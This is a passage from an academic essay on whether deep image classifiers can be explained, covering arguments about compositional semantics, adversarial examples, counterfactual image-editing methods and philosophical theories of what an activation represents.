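Walid Saba, a researcher at Northeastern University, accepts that explanation requires semantics but thinks that networks cannot provide it. In *New Research Vindicates Fodor and Pylyshyn*, a post for Communications of the ACM, he recommends conceding defeat. His argument has three premises:

1. There can be no explanation without semantics.
2. There can be no semantics without invertible composition, that is, without a way to recover the parts from which a representation was built.
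3. Composition in deep networks cannot be inverted.

It follows that nobody can explain a deep network. Saba illustrates this with neuron 41435, which he supposes has only two inputs, x₁ and x₂, with weights w₁ and w₂. If the neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs whenever that sum is positive, infinitely many combinations of the four numbers produce an activation of 0.87, so nobody can tell from the activation alone which combination produced it.

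In a trained network, however, the weights are fixed. Suppose they are 0.6 and 0.9. Inputs of 0.7 and 0.5 give 0.42 + 0.45 = 0.87, and inputs of 0.1 and 0.9 give 0.06 + 0.81 = 0.87. Someone who knows only the output can't tell which inputs produced it, but anyone with access to the network can record the two inputs for the picture in question instead of inferring them from the output.

A many-to-one relation does not prevent something from having a meaning either. The word "hubcap" applies to discs of many designs, and a listener cannot tell from the word which one the speaker saw. Many combinations of income and debt can produce the same bank score, and the loan sentence still explains a refusal. If a representation had to reveal exactly what produced it, no category would have a meaning. A unit that reached 0.87 for both hubcaps and cats would be a more serious problem, but that depends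 on the particular unit and does not follow from the arithmetic of weighted sums.

Saba also says that a single hidden unit cannot represent anything meaningful, but that a collection of units usually represents something, such as a cat's whiskers. Here Saba comes close to granting what Browne and Swift need, because an explanation could refer to the activations of several units at once.

He credits the second and third premises to the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), they compared classical theories of the mind, which describe thinking as the manipulation of symbols, with connectionist theories, which describe it as activity in networks. They argued that both kinds of theory assume states that represent things, and that they differ mainly in that only classical theories are committed to representations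 with "combinatorial syntactic and semantic structure", in which the parts and their arrangement determine the meaning of the whole. Such structure readily explains why someone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John".

This argument is about whether networks can explain human thought, and it does not imply that activations lack meaning. *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) summarises it as a dilemma. If a network's representations have no structure, the network only associates one thing with another, which accounts for little of cognition. If they do have structure, the network merely shows how a brain might implement a classical system. The second possibility may disappoint a connectionist psychologist, but it would suit someone who wants to explain a network, because the explanation could refer to the structured representations.

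Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that several researchers had already tried to build structured representations into networks. A well-known method is the tensor product, which Paul Smolensky described in 1990. It represents each part of a structure by a vector called a filler, and the part's position in the structure by a vector called a role. Multiplying every number in the filler by every number in the role gives a grid of products, and adding up the grids for all the parts gives a representation of the whole:

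T = f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ

Take "John loves Mary", with f₁ = (1, 2) for John and f₂ = (3, 1) for Mary. The role of the person who loves is r₁ = (0.6, 0.8), and the role of the person who is loved is r₂ = (0.8, −0.6). The sum is a grid of four numbers, with 3 and −1 in the first row and 2 and 1 in the second. Each number mixes contributions from John and Mary, so the individual parts appear to be lost. But multiplying the grid by r₁ gives

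(3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8, 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8) = (1, 2)

which is John again, and multiplying it by r₂ gives (3, 1), which is Mary. "Mary loves John" produces a different grid, so the representation also preserves who loves whom.

The recovery works because r₁ and r₂ have length one and are at right angles. With a slightly different multiplication, it also works for any set of roles in which none is a weighted sum of the others. If there are more roles than dimensions, the parts interfere and exact recovery is no longer possible in general. Even so, one method of exact recovery is enough to refute the claim that composition in a network can never be inverted.

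Smolensky designed his vectors by hand, so the method does not show that ordinary training leads to anything similar. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the parts of a tensor product are not really present in it the way words are present in a sentence, and so cannot cause anything. Woydt and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, claim that no network has yet learned to combine concepts as systematically as people do. *Explainability Through Systematicity* (2025) rejects the supposed conflict between networks and systematic thought, but holds that networks still fail to meet a harder version of the challenge. A network could fail tests of systematicity and still have a unit that reliably responds to hubcaps, so these tests do not decide whether hidden layers have meanings.

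### Adversarial examples as faithful explanations

Another objection is that adversarial examples do explain something. The statement "the network would have output 'ostrich' if the pixels had had these values" is true, so it is faithful to the model in the same narrow sense as the loan sentence. On this view, an adversarial example shows how the network actually classifies images, and people find it baffling because they classify images differently.

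Following Ilyas and colleagues, Freiesleben suspects that a better distance measure would not eliminate adversarial examples, because networks have not learned the robust concepts people use to tell objects apart. An engineer may learn a good deal from an adversarial example, or at least that the model relies on something unexpected.

The objection shows that explanations can fail in two ways that Browne and Swift do not clearly separate. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, an adversarial example can be faithful without being plausible. Still, a list of altered pixel values is a poor explanation even for an engineer, because it applies to only one image. It does not show what pattern the network responded to or which other images would be affected. To show that, someone would have to describe the pattern in general terms, which again requires some kind of meaning.

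If people have no name for the pattern, finding that meaning may be harder than Browne and Swift suggest, because they look for correlations with concepts people already have. A network might recognise cars partly by hubcaps and partly by a faint texture that nobody has noticed. The sentence about neuron 41435 could then describe the hubcaps accurately but omit the texture that decided the label.

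## Meaningful image counterfactuals without reading the hidden layers

Networks do rely on patterns like that texture. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues altered the photographs in a training set so that a network misclassified them, for example labelling a dog as a cat, and then relabelled each photograph with the network's wrong answer. The alterations were too small to see, so nearly all the new labels looked wrong to people. Yet a second network trained only on these photographs classified ordinary photographs far better than chance. The alterations that turned dogs into "cats" must therefore contain patterns that correlate with cats in ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues called these predictive but fragile patterns non-robust.

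If a counterfactual changes only these patterns, nobody can see what changed. Engineers can avoid this by training the classifier not to use the patterns, or by restricting the search to changes that people can see. Neither approach requires knowing what a hidden unit responds to, so both count against the claim that a network that takes pixels as input can be explained only through its hidden layers.

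### Training the classifier to resist attacks

Ordinary training adjusts the weights until the network gets the training images right. Adversarial training, in the form that Madry and colleagues made standard in 2018, adjusts them until it also gets the worst nearby version of each image right:

minimise the average of max L(f(x + δ), y), where no value in δ is larger than ε

Here L is the loss, which measures how wrong the output is for the true label y. To find a bad δ, the training program takes several small steps in the direction that increases the loss, and after each step it cuts back any value in δ that exceeds ε. It then adjusts the weights as usual, but using the altered image.

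A linear classifier shows why adversarial training removes faint patterns. Suppose a pixel value is on average m above the midpoint in one class and m below it in the other. A weight of size |w| on that value adds |w|m to the average score for the right class, and an attacker who can change the value by up to ε can subtract |w|ε. Under attack, the weight helps on average only if m is larger than ε. A common limit for ε is 8/255, or eight brightness levels. Adversarial training therefore discourages the classifier from using any value that differs by less than that between classes, even if thousands of such values together would predict the class well. The gradient of a linear score, its slope with respect to each input variable, is the list of weights, so a counterfactual search on the retrained classifier will mostly change values in which the classes differ clearly.

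In deep networks the effect is less tidy, but following the gradient of a robust classifier often adds parts that people recognise, such as the ears of the target animal. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), which uses a robust classifier to steer an image generator towards a chosen class, cites Srinivas and Fleuret's 2021 finding that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy. An accurate classifier therefore may not have readable gradients. Adversarial training constrains the gradient because it defends against attacks computed from that gradient. Srinivas and other colleagues later proposed a geometric explanation for perceptual alignment. If a model reacts less to changes that leave the data manifold than to changes along it, its gradient points mostly along the manifold,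 where images look natural.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* shows how incomplete the improvement is. The experiment started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network was more than 90% confident in a given class, such as horse. For an ordinary network that classifies images into the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and for one that withstood attacks on 43% of test images, the resulting images still looked like noise. For a network that withstood attacks on 71%, the published samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable, but those for the other seven classes were not.

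The same work estimates the number of independent directions in which the images accepted as one class vary. The estimate is (Σλ)² / Σλ², where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the main directions. It equals the number of directions when all the variances are the same. The estimate was about 10 for real photographs of one class, about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for the ordinary network, and about 250 for the most robust networks. Even the most robust networks therefore accept many images that no person would.

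Starting from noise is a harder test than a counterfactual search, which starts from a real photograph and changes only part of it. Adversarial training has a more serious limitation for explanation, because it produces a different classifier. If a hospital wants to know why its current system flagged a scan, a readable counterfactual from a robust replacement describes only how the replacement classifies scans.

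### Searching through a generator

The alternative leaves the classifier unchanged and restricts the images that the search can consider. The search adjusts a code z instead of pixels, and a generative model, or generator, G turns z into a realistic image.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, describe a particularly simple version. An encoder first finds a code whose image resembles the original. The program then repeats the step

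z ← z + η ∇f(G(z))

where f is the classifier's score for the target class, ∇ is the gradient with respect to z, and η is the step size. It stops when f(G(z)) reaches a chosen value. There is no distance penalty to tune. The result tends to stay near the original because the search starts there and stops as soon as it succeeds.

One of their examples is a handwritten six that a network classified as a zero, giving "zero" a probability of 0.82 and "six" 0.15. During the search, a stroke at the top left grew longer, which visibly made the digit a better six, and after 1,000 steps the probability of "six" had risen to 0.70. But it had already risen to 0.27 before the first step, when the generator redrew the digit from its code, so more than a fifth of the total rise came from the redrawing.

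Goldwasser and Hooker also applied the method to CelebA, which contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, with classifiers for smiling, youth, attractiveness and gender. The edited faces look realistic, but for some people the generator had changed the profile, eyes or hair before the search began. They acknowledge that the counterfactuals can only be as good as the generator. They did not compare their method with a wide range of others because they were aiming for ease of use rather than the best images.

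### Adversarial examples on the data manifold

A generator prevents the search from producing static, but the search can still produce adversarial examples. The non-robust patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found predict the class because they are present in real photographs. A generator that imitates real photographs closely enough can reproduce these patterns, so the search can slightly alter a picture of a cat in a way that only the classifier detects, and the classifier will label it "dog" even though it still looks like a natural picture of a cat.

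Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, tested this with photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. One method they compared, VSGD, updates the code in essentially the same way as Goldwasser and Hooker do, and it changed the classifier's answer for 92% of the images. REVISE, an older method that adds a penalty for changing pixels, did so for 98%. They then used a robust network to measure whether the edited images had moved to where real examples of the target class lie, with positive scores meaning that they had. VSGD scored −0.14 and REVISE −0.48, so in most cases where the label changed, the animal seems not to have changed convincingly.

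Their own method changed the classification of 95% of the images and scored 0.74. It measures distance by how much the activations change in several hidden layers of a separate, robust network. It starts with a real image of the target class, such as a dog when the original is a cat, and generates a series of images between the two. In the first phase, it adjusts the intermediate images so that the robust network's activations change as little as possible from one to the next. In the second, it also adjusts the dog image at the end of the series, requires the original classifier to keep classifying it as a dog, and gradually shortens the series towards the cat.

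Zaher and colleagues present this as a reply to Browne and Swift. They agree that realism does not separate explanations from attacks, but they argue that a suitable distance measure can. Their result doesn't quite establish this, because the starting point also matters. An invisible alteration hardly changes a robust network's activations, so a search that started at the cat could still find such an alteration nearby. Zaher and colleagues call the choice of starting point critical. The score of 0.74 also comes from the same kind of robust representation that their method optimises, which gives the method an advantage. Still, the method uses hidden layers only to measure similarity, so nobody has to interpret their individual units.

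### The smooth counterfactual explorer

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, address the same problem with a diffusion model, a generator that learns what photographs normally look like by training to remove noise added to them. They start from three criteria that Swartout and Moore proposed in 1993 for explaining expert systems. Here, fidelity means that the edit follows the classifier's main tendencies rather than a local quirk. Understandability means that only a few recognisable things change, and sufficiency means that the user sees several different ways to change the answer.

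Their program, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), works as follows:

1. It trains a smoothed copy of the classifier, f̂, to give the same outputs as the original f. The training images include attacked images and blends of two photographs, and the copy uses smoother functions inside its units.
2. It adds noise ε to the current image z and runs the diffusion model's denoising step d several times. It then moves the image a short way in the direction that lowers the copy's score for the current class: z ← z − γ ∇f̂(d(…d(z + ε))). Passing the gradient back through the denoising steps suppresses changes that would not look natural.
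3. It blocks changes that an earlier counterfactual for the same photograph has already used. If the first one removed a bow tie, the next has to keep it.
4. It resets parts of the image to their original pixels, so that only the main changes remain. A penalty on the L1 distance also keeps the edit small.
5. It gives the image to the original classifier. If the answer has changed, the program saves the image and starts again for the next counterfactual. Otherwise it returns to step 2.

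SCE differs from most earlier methods in using a smoothed copy of the classifier. An image classifier's score has many small bumps, even along the data manifold, and a search can cross the decision boundary at one of them with a meaningless edit. Averaging the slope over a neighbourhood would even out the bumps but take too much computation, so SCE trains a smoother classifier instead.

Bender and colleagues compared SCE with three other diffusion-based methods (ACE, DiME and FastDiME), none of which uses a smoothed copy or enforces variety. The tests used smiles and blond hair in CelebA, smiles in photographs with an artificial copyright tag, computer-drawn squares, and Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting tumours. In the last four settings of the table, the training data contained a misleading cue. For instance, the tag tended to appear with smiles, and the tumour images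 all came from one hospital.

The first figure in each cell is the percentage of images for which the method's edit changed the classifier's answer. The second is the percentage of those successful edits that also changed the answer of a new copy of the classifier, trained from different random weights. An edit that works only because of a quirk in the original classifier's weights should not change the new copy's answer.

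| Task and network | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, ResNet-18 | 99.0 / 98.0 | 100.0 / 91.0 | 100.0 / 78.0 | 81.0 / 92.6 |
| Blond hair, ResNet-18 | 51.0 / 80.4 | 92.0 / 64.1 | 75.0 / 52.3 | 91.0 / 97.8 |
| Smile with tag, ResNet-18 | 34.0 / 55.9 | 88.5 / 12.4 | 57.5 / 14.8 | 94.0 / 100.0 |
| Smile with tag, vision transformer | 59.0 / 54.6 | 90.0 / 15.6 | 75.0 / 10.7 | 66.5 / 63.9 |
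| Squares, ResNet-18 | 3.4 / 100.0 | 31.9 / 28.4 | 24.0 / 36.7 | 100.0 / 96.1 |
| Tumours, ResNet-18 | 56.5 / 29.2 | 93.0 / 44.6 | 77.5 / 60.0 | 53.0 / 100.0 |

SCE has the best second figure in four of the six settings. ACE does better on the squares, but its figure covers only the 3.4% of images where it succeeded. ACE is clearly ahead on ordinary smiles, where 97% of all its attempts passed both tests, compared with 75% for SCE. With the copyright tag, most of the edits that DiME and FastDiME found did not carry over to the new copy. These edits had changed one network's answer without changing anything that a near-identical network relied on.

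The squares are useful because the designers know everything that varies: the brightness of the square and the background, and the square's two coordinates. The classifier was supposed to classify the square but had learned to classify the background. SCE's counterfactuals exposed this mistake by changing the background. When Bender and colleagues removed the diffusion model from SCE, it changed the classifier's answer for only 48.5% of the images, and only 41.4% of those edits carried over. Without the smoothed copy, it changed the answer for 2%, because the search got stuck.

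They also measured whether the counterfactuals help repair a classifier. A simulated teacher who knows the correct answers looks at each counterfactual, and the program retrains the classifier with the teacher's corrections. The gain is the share of errors this removes. For the squares it was 93.4% with SCE, 9.3% with DiME, zero with ACE and slightly negative with FastDiME. For tumours the difference was smaller, 22.0% with SCE and 16.3% with FastDiME.

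The size of SCE's lead depends on the test procedure. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) reran the four methods under a different protocol in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, which also tests a new method that edits along directions in a network's own layers. For the squares, SCE's gain was again about 91%, but DiME now reached 69% and FastDiME 66%.

They also found a weakness in the second test. An alteration that means nothing to people can change the answers of both the original classifier and its copies, and it then scores as well as a real change of hair colour. In a random sample of faces, SCE often changed the answer by painting masks and textures on them. Since SCE searches on one copy of the classifier and the test uses another, it may be especially good at finding changes that work on more than one copy. Bender and colleagues therefore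 give more weight to the gain, because a classifier learns nothing useful from a meaningless alteration. On blond hair, SCE's gain was 23%, well below what its transfer rate of 96.5% would suggest.

### Going past the classifier's own boundary

The methods above stop soon after the classifier's answer changes. *LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) can deliberately go further. It learns a flow, a reversible rule for the direction and speed at which to move each code. To turn a handwritten eight into a six, it runs the flow backwards with the label "eight", which removes what makes the digit an eight but keeps the handwriting style. It then runs the flow forwards with the label "six" to add what makes a six.

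A complete exchange would change more than necessary, so the program takes small steps in both directions. If c₁ stands for the original class, c₂ for the target class and r for everything else, the code after such a step is roughly

αc₁ + (1 − α)c₂ + r

with α below 1. The program repeats this until the classifier's answer changes. It needs only the classifier's labels and no gradients, so in principle a person could take the classifier's place. On a set of handwritten digits, 98.7% of the resulting images received the target label, compared with 82.8% for a gradient search through the same generator.

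An optional second stage moves the image further toward the target class after the classifier's answer has changed. Cao and colleagues call the results reliable counterfactuals, because the classifier's boundary may be in the wrong place and an image just beyond it may not be a convincing six. They tested ordinary and reliable counterfactuals on photographs of galaxies, using a classifier trained on only 20% of the training data. Its accuracy was 81.1%. Retraining it with ordinary counterfactuals added lowered its accuracy to 79.7%, while adding reliable ones raised it to 82.4%. A classifier trained on all the real data reached 85.3%.

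This makes the reliable counterfactuals good training examples but doubtful explanations. They improved the classifier because they contained information about galaxies that it had not yet learned, and so could not have used in its earlier decisions. The ordinary counterfactuals were worse training examples but stayed closer to the boundary the classifier used.

### Whether the edit shows the classifier's reasons

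Any method that edits images through a generator can have a similar problem. Imagine a smile classifier that depends only on whether teeth are visible. In most photographs, people who show their teeth also have raised cheeks and narrowed eyes. The generator has learned this correlation, so it is likely to relax the cheeks and eyes when the search hides the teeth. The result is a convincing serious face, but a viewer might conclude that the classifier also depends on the eyes, when that change came from the generator.

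SCE searches with a smoothed copy of the classifier but stops only when the original classifier's label changes, and Goldwasser and Hooker use the original throughout. If the original classifier labels the edited face "not smiling", the counterfactual is true for that face. The bank can make the same check by entering an income of £45,000, but it changes only one variable, while the generator may change several things at once. The check therefore confirms that the changes together are enough to change the label, but not that each of them was needed.

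One can narrow this down by undoing parts of the edit and running the classifier again. SCE does something similar when it resets regions to their original pixels. It also helps that SCE blocks changes it has already used. For blond hair, one counterfactual changed the colour and another changed features that make a face look male or female. Because the second could not reuse the colour change, it is evidence that the classifier also relied on a person's apparent sex. But Bender and colleagues point out that these mechanisms work only when the relevant features are in different places in the image, so they cannot separate a change of skin tone from a change of lighting on the same face.

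A generator can also hide a reason for the classifier's decision. If a classifier recognises tumours partly by a faint trace of one hospital's scanner, and the generator cannot reproduce that trace, no counterfactual will contain it. The search may still succeed by changing the tissue, and the doctor will then see a sensible edit that doesn't show the scanner's influence. Smoothing carries the same risk, because the irregularities that SCE smooths out are part of the original classifier and may have decided a particular case. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, these filters make an explanation more plausible but can make it less faithful. Bender and colleagues recognise this danger and prefer an ugly counterfactual that exposes a classifier's flaw to a beautiful one that conceals it.

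Finally, an edited image comes without a verbal description of what changed. A viewer can usually describe a longer stroke in a six without anyone having labelled a hidden unit, but subtle edits to a face are harder to describe. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore train additional models to score how much the edit changed each of a list of attributes, such as lipstick, wavy hair or a big nose. In one case, the gender counterfactual had removed a person's hair below the ears, but the scores did not show this because hair length was not on the list. Even with a complete list, the scores would show only how the two pictures differ, not which of those attributes the classifier itself represents while computing its answer.

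## What it takes for an activation to mean something

To find out which attributes a classifier itself represents, researchers need a standard for when an activation represents something. Suppose they find a unit in an image classifier that tends to be active when a photograph shows a hubcap, and conclude that the unit means "hubcap". Philosophers would call the unit's activation the vehicle and hubcaps the content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that machine-learning researchers use the word "feature" for both. The vehicle is easy to identify in this example, but it is harder to say what makes its content hubcaps rather than wheels or shiny discs.

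### Correlation

The weakest standard is the reliable correlation that Browne and Swift ask for. Say that the unit fires when its activation exceeds some threshold. It fires on 95% of photographs with a hubcap and on 2% of photographs without one, which sounds reliable. But suppose only 1% of photographs show a hubcap. Out of 10,000 photographs, 100 have a hubcap and the unit fires on 95 of them. It also fires on 198 of the other 9,900. The share of firings that are right is therefore

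95 / (95 + 198) ≈ 0.32

To be right 90% of the times it fires, the unit could fire on only about 0.1% of the photographs without hubcaps.

The figure also depends on the test set. If half the photographs showed hubcaps, the same unit would be right 98% of the times it fired, and the correlation coefficient would be 0.93 instead of 0.55. Researchers who test a unit on a balanced set can easily overestimate how well it works on ordinary photographs.

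Gröger and colleagues proved that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and properties grows with model size (cited in Landau and Keren, *The Concept of Representation in ML*, 2026). When they corrected for this, many of the similarities that others had reported between different models' activations disappeared.

Even a strong correlation would not settle what the unit means. Suppose 150 of the 198 false alarms are dinner plates. The description "hubcap or dinner plate" then fits 245 of the 293 firings (84%), many more than "hubcap" does. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. In Landau and Keren's version, a horse in poor light triggers the state that usually occurs with dogs. If content is whatever causes the state, the state means "dog or horse in poor light", and the horse did not trigger it by mistake.

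The activation could also mean something on the causal path from the hubcap to the unit, such as the light the hubcap reflects or the resulting pixel values. The activation is an exact function of the pixels, so some complicated pattern of pixel values correlates with it perfectly. If correlation alone determined meaning, that pattern would be a better candidate for the unit's meaning than hubcaps.

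### Information, use and misrepresentation

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding asks for more than correlation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property in relation to a task:

1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
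3. Misrepresentation: an activation can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property for a particular input.

She wrote them for language models but intends them to apply to many kinds of network, and she gives a test for each.

For information, the test is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations, and to check it on new inputs. The quantity of interest is

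I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the activation h. A probe's expected loss cannot be smaller than the remaining uncertainty, so a low loss guarantees that the activations carry some minimum of information. With hubcaps in 1% of photographs, the initial uncertainty is about 0.081 bits. It falls to 0.033 bits once one knows whether the unit fired. The unit thus removes about 59% of the uncertainty, although two thirds of its firings are false alarms, and it would probably pass.

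Later layers may still not use the information. To test whether they use it, researchers change the activation and look at the output. The change has to make probes less certain about hubcaps. Since nobody knows how the later layers read the information, Harding requires this of every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for them. The outputs of probes for other properties, such as colour, should stay about the same.

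If the network uses a piece of information, removing it should make the output worse in a way that reflects what was removed. One of Harding's referees gave the example of a language model that has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information about singular and plural makes the two equally likely, the model was using it. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the removal has damaged something else. Similarly, removing hubcap information should make the classifier less sure of "car" when a hubcap is visible, without changing its output on photographs of cats.

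Setting the unit to zero does not remove the information by Harding's definition. A good probe gives a hubcap a probability of 32% when the unit fires and 0.05% when it is silent. Switching the unit off on a photograph of a car therefore makes the probe's prediction more certain, since a zero indicates that there is no hubcap. To remove the information, researchers would have to find an intermediate activation at which probes' predictions are less certain than before.

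One can test whether an activation misrepresents something by correcting it and checking whether the output improves. Harding imagines that BERT, a language model from Google, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that someone attributes the error to an activation that represents "waltzes" as a verb. If that explanation is right, changing the activation so that probes classify the word as a noun should raise BERT's probability for "grammatical". For the hubcap unit, one could take a photograph of a building with a round window that the network has labelled "car" and lower the unit's activation to its usual level for photographs without hubcaps. If the label changes to "building", the unit had misrepresented the window as a hubcap.

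No experiment can try every probe or control for every other property. Harding therefore treats her tests as ideals that experiments approximate, and her conditions as building blocks for a theory instead of a strict definition. She also allows that it may sometimes be indeterminate which of two properties a unit represents, for example if nobody can alter the information about hubcaps without altering the information about wheels.

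*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about it less general and so less useful for explanation. It also rejects the third condition, arguing that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success at a task. The hubcap unit could be an example, since most of its firings are wrong but the network may still label photographs correctly if other units outweigh the false alarms. Harding partly allows for this, saying that a misrepresentation usually, though not always, makes performance worse. But her test measures improvement in the output, so it could miss errors that other units had already compensated for.

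### What training selected the unit to do

Teleosemantic theories answer Fodor's problem by tying content to function. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to, because pumping blood is why hearts exist. In the classic versions of the theory, an internal state also gets its function from its history, and it represents what it has the function of indicating or of helping the system respond to. If the unit developed because responding to hubcaps helped the network recognise cars, it means "hubcap", and firing at a dinner plate is an error.

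For animals the relevant history is mainly evolution, which artificial networks lack. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined an extreme case in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of a person. This "Swampman" works just like the original but has no past, so on a strict teleosemantic view his brain states represent nothing. Nicholas Shea accepted in 2018 that such a creature would at first have no settled representations. But as Landau and Keren explain, Shea thinks it would acquire them by learning from feedback and developing stable patterns of success. On that view, training can give a network the relevant history that animals get mainly from evolution.

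Ordinary training connects the unit's history to its use. It adjusts a weight w leading into the unit in proportion to

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂h)(∂h/∂w)

where L is the loss and h is the unit's activation. The factor ∂L/∂h measures how much the activation affects the loss. If the later layers ignore the unit, this factor is zero, and the loss cannot shape what the unit responds to. Shea also makes content depend on what the later parts of a system are set up to do with a state, so finding the meaning of a unit requires studying the layers after it as well as the images that make it fire.

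But a unit's training history does not always determine a single content. If every hubcap in the training photographs was a shiny disc near the ground, responding to shiny discs near the ground would have reduced the loss just as much as responding to hubcaps. Harding also mentions that engineers often train a model for one purpose and then tune it for another. Suppose they tune the car classifier to sort photographs of kitchens, and the later layers come to use the hubcap unit to recognise plates. A teleosemanticist then has to say which stage of training determines the unit's meaning, or when the meaning changed.

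### Theories of reference

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, approach the question through the philosophy of language. They tell a story about Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because an AI system called SmartCredit gave her a credit score of 550. Lucie points to a unit in the middle of the network whose output is 13,483 and asks what that number shows about her, and the bank replies that it means nothing by itself.

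Cappelen and Dever think that much interpretability research looks for meaning in the wrong place. Examining the molecules of a banknote would never show why it is valuable, because its value depends on how people use it. They argue that content similarly depends on a system's surroundings and history, a view called externalism. Their main model is Saul Kripke's theory of names. Parents name a baby, other people learn the name from them, and it passes from speaker to speaker. Someone at the end of this chain can use "Feynman" to refer to Richard Feynman while knowing only that he was a famous physicist, because the chain determines whom the name refers to, not anything in the speaker's head.

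Cappelen and Dever try to keep the role of history in the theory while removing human details that don't apply to SmartCredit, such as taking part in a naming ceremony or intending to use a word as others do. They start from the idea that SmartCredit's output is about credit risk because the system learned from millions of old cases that human assessors had scored.

Cappelen and Dever imagine a stop-sign detector that actually responds to a very complicated property of photographs, which they call S. If the detector's output were about S, a negative result for an altered photograph of a stop sign that lacks S would be correct. The photograph is misclassified only if the output is about stop signs. Freiesleben's requirement that an adversarial example be misclassified therefore assumes that the output has a particular content.

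This approach is harder to apply to hidden units, because nobody labelled the hubcap unit, whereas the output "car" corresponds to a word people use. Cappelen and Dever leave internal states for later work. They also doubt that anyone needs to look inside a network to explain its decisions, because people justified their actions long before they knew about neurons. This goes against Browne and Swift's whole programme, but the comparison is weak for an image classifier, which returns only a label and, unlike a person, cannot say why it chose "car". The inside of a network may well not fix what "car" refers to, as externalism holds, but someone who wants to know whether the label depended on a hubcap still has to alter the photograph or the activations.

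### Where the standards disagree

Three variations on the hubcap unit show where the standards give different verdicts.

| Case | Correlation | Harding's conditions | Teleosemantics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unit fires at hubcaps, but later layers have always ignored it | Means "hubcap" | Does not represent hubcaps | Does not represent hubcaps |
| Later layers use the unit to recognise cars, but all the network's weights arose by chance | Means "hubcap" | Represents hubcaps if it can also be wrong about them | No settled meaning yet |
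| Training shaped the unit to respond to hubcaps, but the network now classifies photographs of kitchens, where the unit fires at plates | Means "plate" | Depends on the task | Still means "hubcap" and is mistaken, on many versions |

Teleosemanticists disagree about the last verdict. Harding notes that some usually deny that a state misrepresents anything when an unusual environment is at fault. Cappelen and Dever give no verdict on hidden units, but their emphasis on history suggests that the chance network's unit would not mean "hubcap".

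A counterfactual explanation requires that later layers use the unit's activation. If they don't, raising the activation cannot change the network's output from "building" to "car", however well the unit correlates with hubcaps. The unit's training history matters less for this purpose, because a network that had the same weights by chance would respond to the change in the same way. The history becomes important for judging whether the unit's activation was an error, for instance when deciding whether to repair the network or use it on different photographs.

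### Concepts and propositions

None of these standards determines whether the unit's content is the concept of a hubcap or a complete statement. Williams and colleagues cite the philosopher David Chalmers (2025), who points out that general talk of "features" obscures this difference. An activation might represent an object or a property, such as Paris or being a capital, or it might represent a whole proposition, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

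Harding's third condition requires that an activation can be wrong. The concept "hubcap" is neither true nor false, so an activation can be wrong only if it amounts to a claim, such as "there is a hubcap in this photograph". Even a claim like this doesn't specify which object has which property. Suppose a network has separate units for "red", "blue", "car" and "building", and all four fire. The photograph might show a red car in front of a blue building or a blue car in front of a red one. Someone who wants to explain what would have happened if the car had been blue needs to know how the network represents which thing has which colour, and a list of active concepts does not show this.

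The same proposition can also play different roles. Williams and colleagues point out that believing that the house is on fire is very different from intending to set it on fire. They describe whether networks have anything like this distinction as an important but little-studied question. The distinction hardly arises for an image classifier, but it would matter for explaining a system that acts.

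### Concepts that people lack

So far the candidate meanings have been ordinary English words. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) questions the assumption that networks that perform the same tasks as people must develop the same concepts. He counts something as a human concept if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. "Smartphone" is a human concept now but was not a hundred years ago.

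Freiesleben's example is a network that distinguishes sweaters from shoes. It could use their overall shape, which defines the two classes, or other cues that people use, such as pleats and shoelaces. It could also use a texture that is typical of sweaters but that people ignore, or accidents of the data set such as the background. Freiesleben thinks networks use all of these. Engineers can reuse parts of a trained network for a related task, which would not work if the network had learned only accidents of its data. Like Ilyas and colleagues, Freiesleben also takes adversarial examples as evidence that networks use non-human concepts. He speculates that many more of the concepts useful for prediction are probably ones people do not use than ones they do.

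Freiesleben also doubts that single units represent the human concepts that networks learn. For him, part of a model represents a concept if it is active for instances of the concept and if removing or changing it removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. This is close to Harding's conditions of information and use. He applies this definition to a study by Bau and colleagues (2017), who compared the area of an image where a unit responds strongly with the area that people had marked as showing a concept. Their score is the area shared by the two divided by the total area they cover, and they counted a score of 0.04 as a match. If the two areas are 100 pixels each, about 8 shared pixels are enough. The best examples they showed scored only about 0.3, or about 46 shared pixels in this case.

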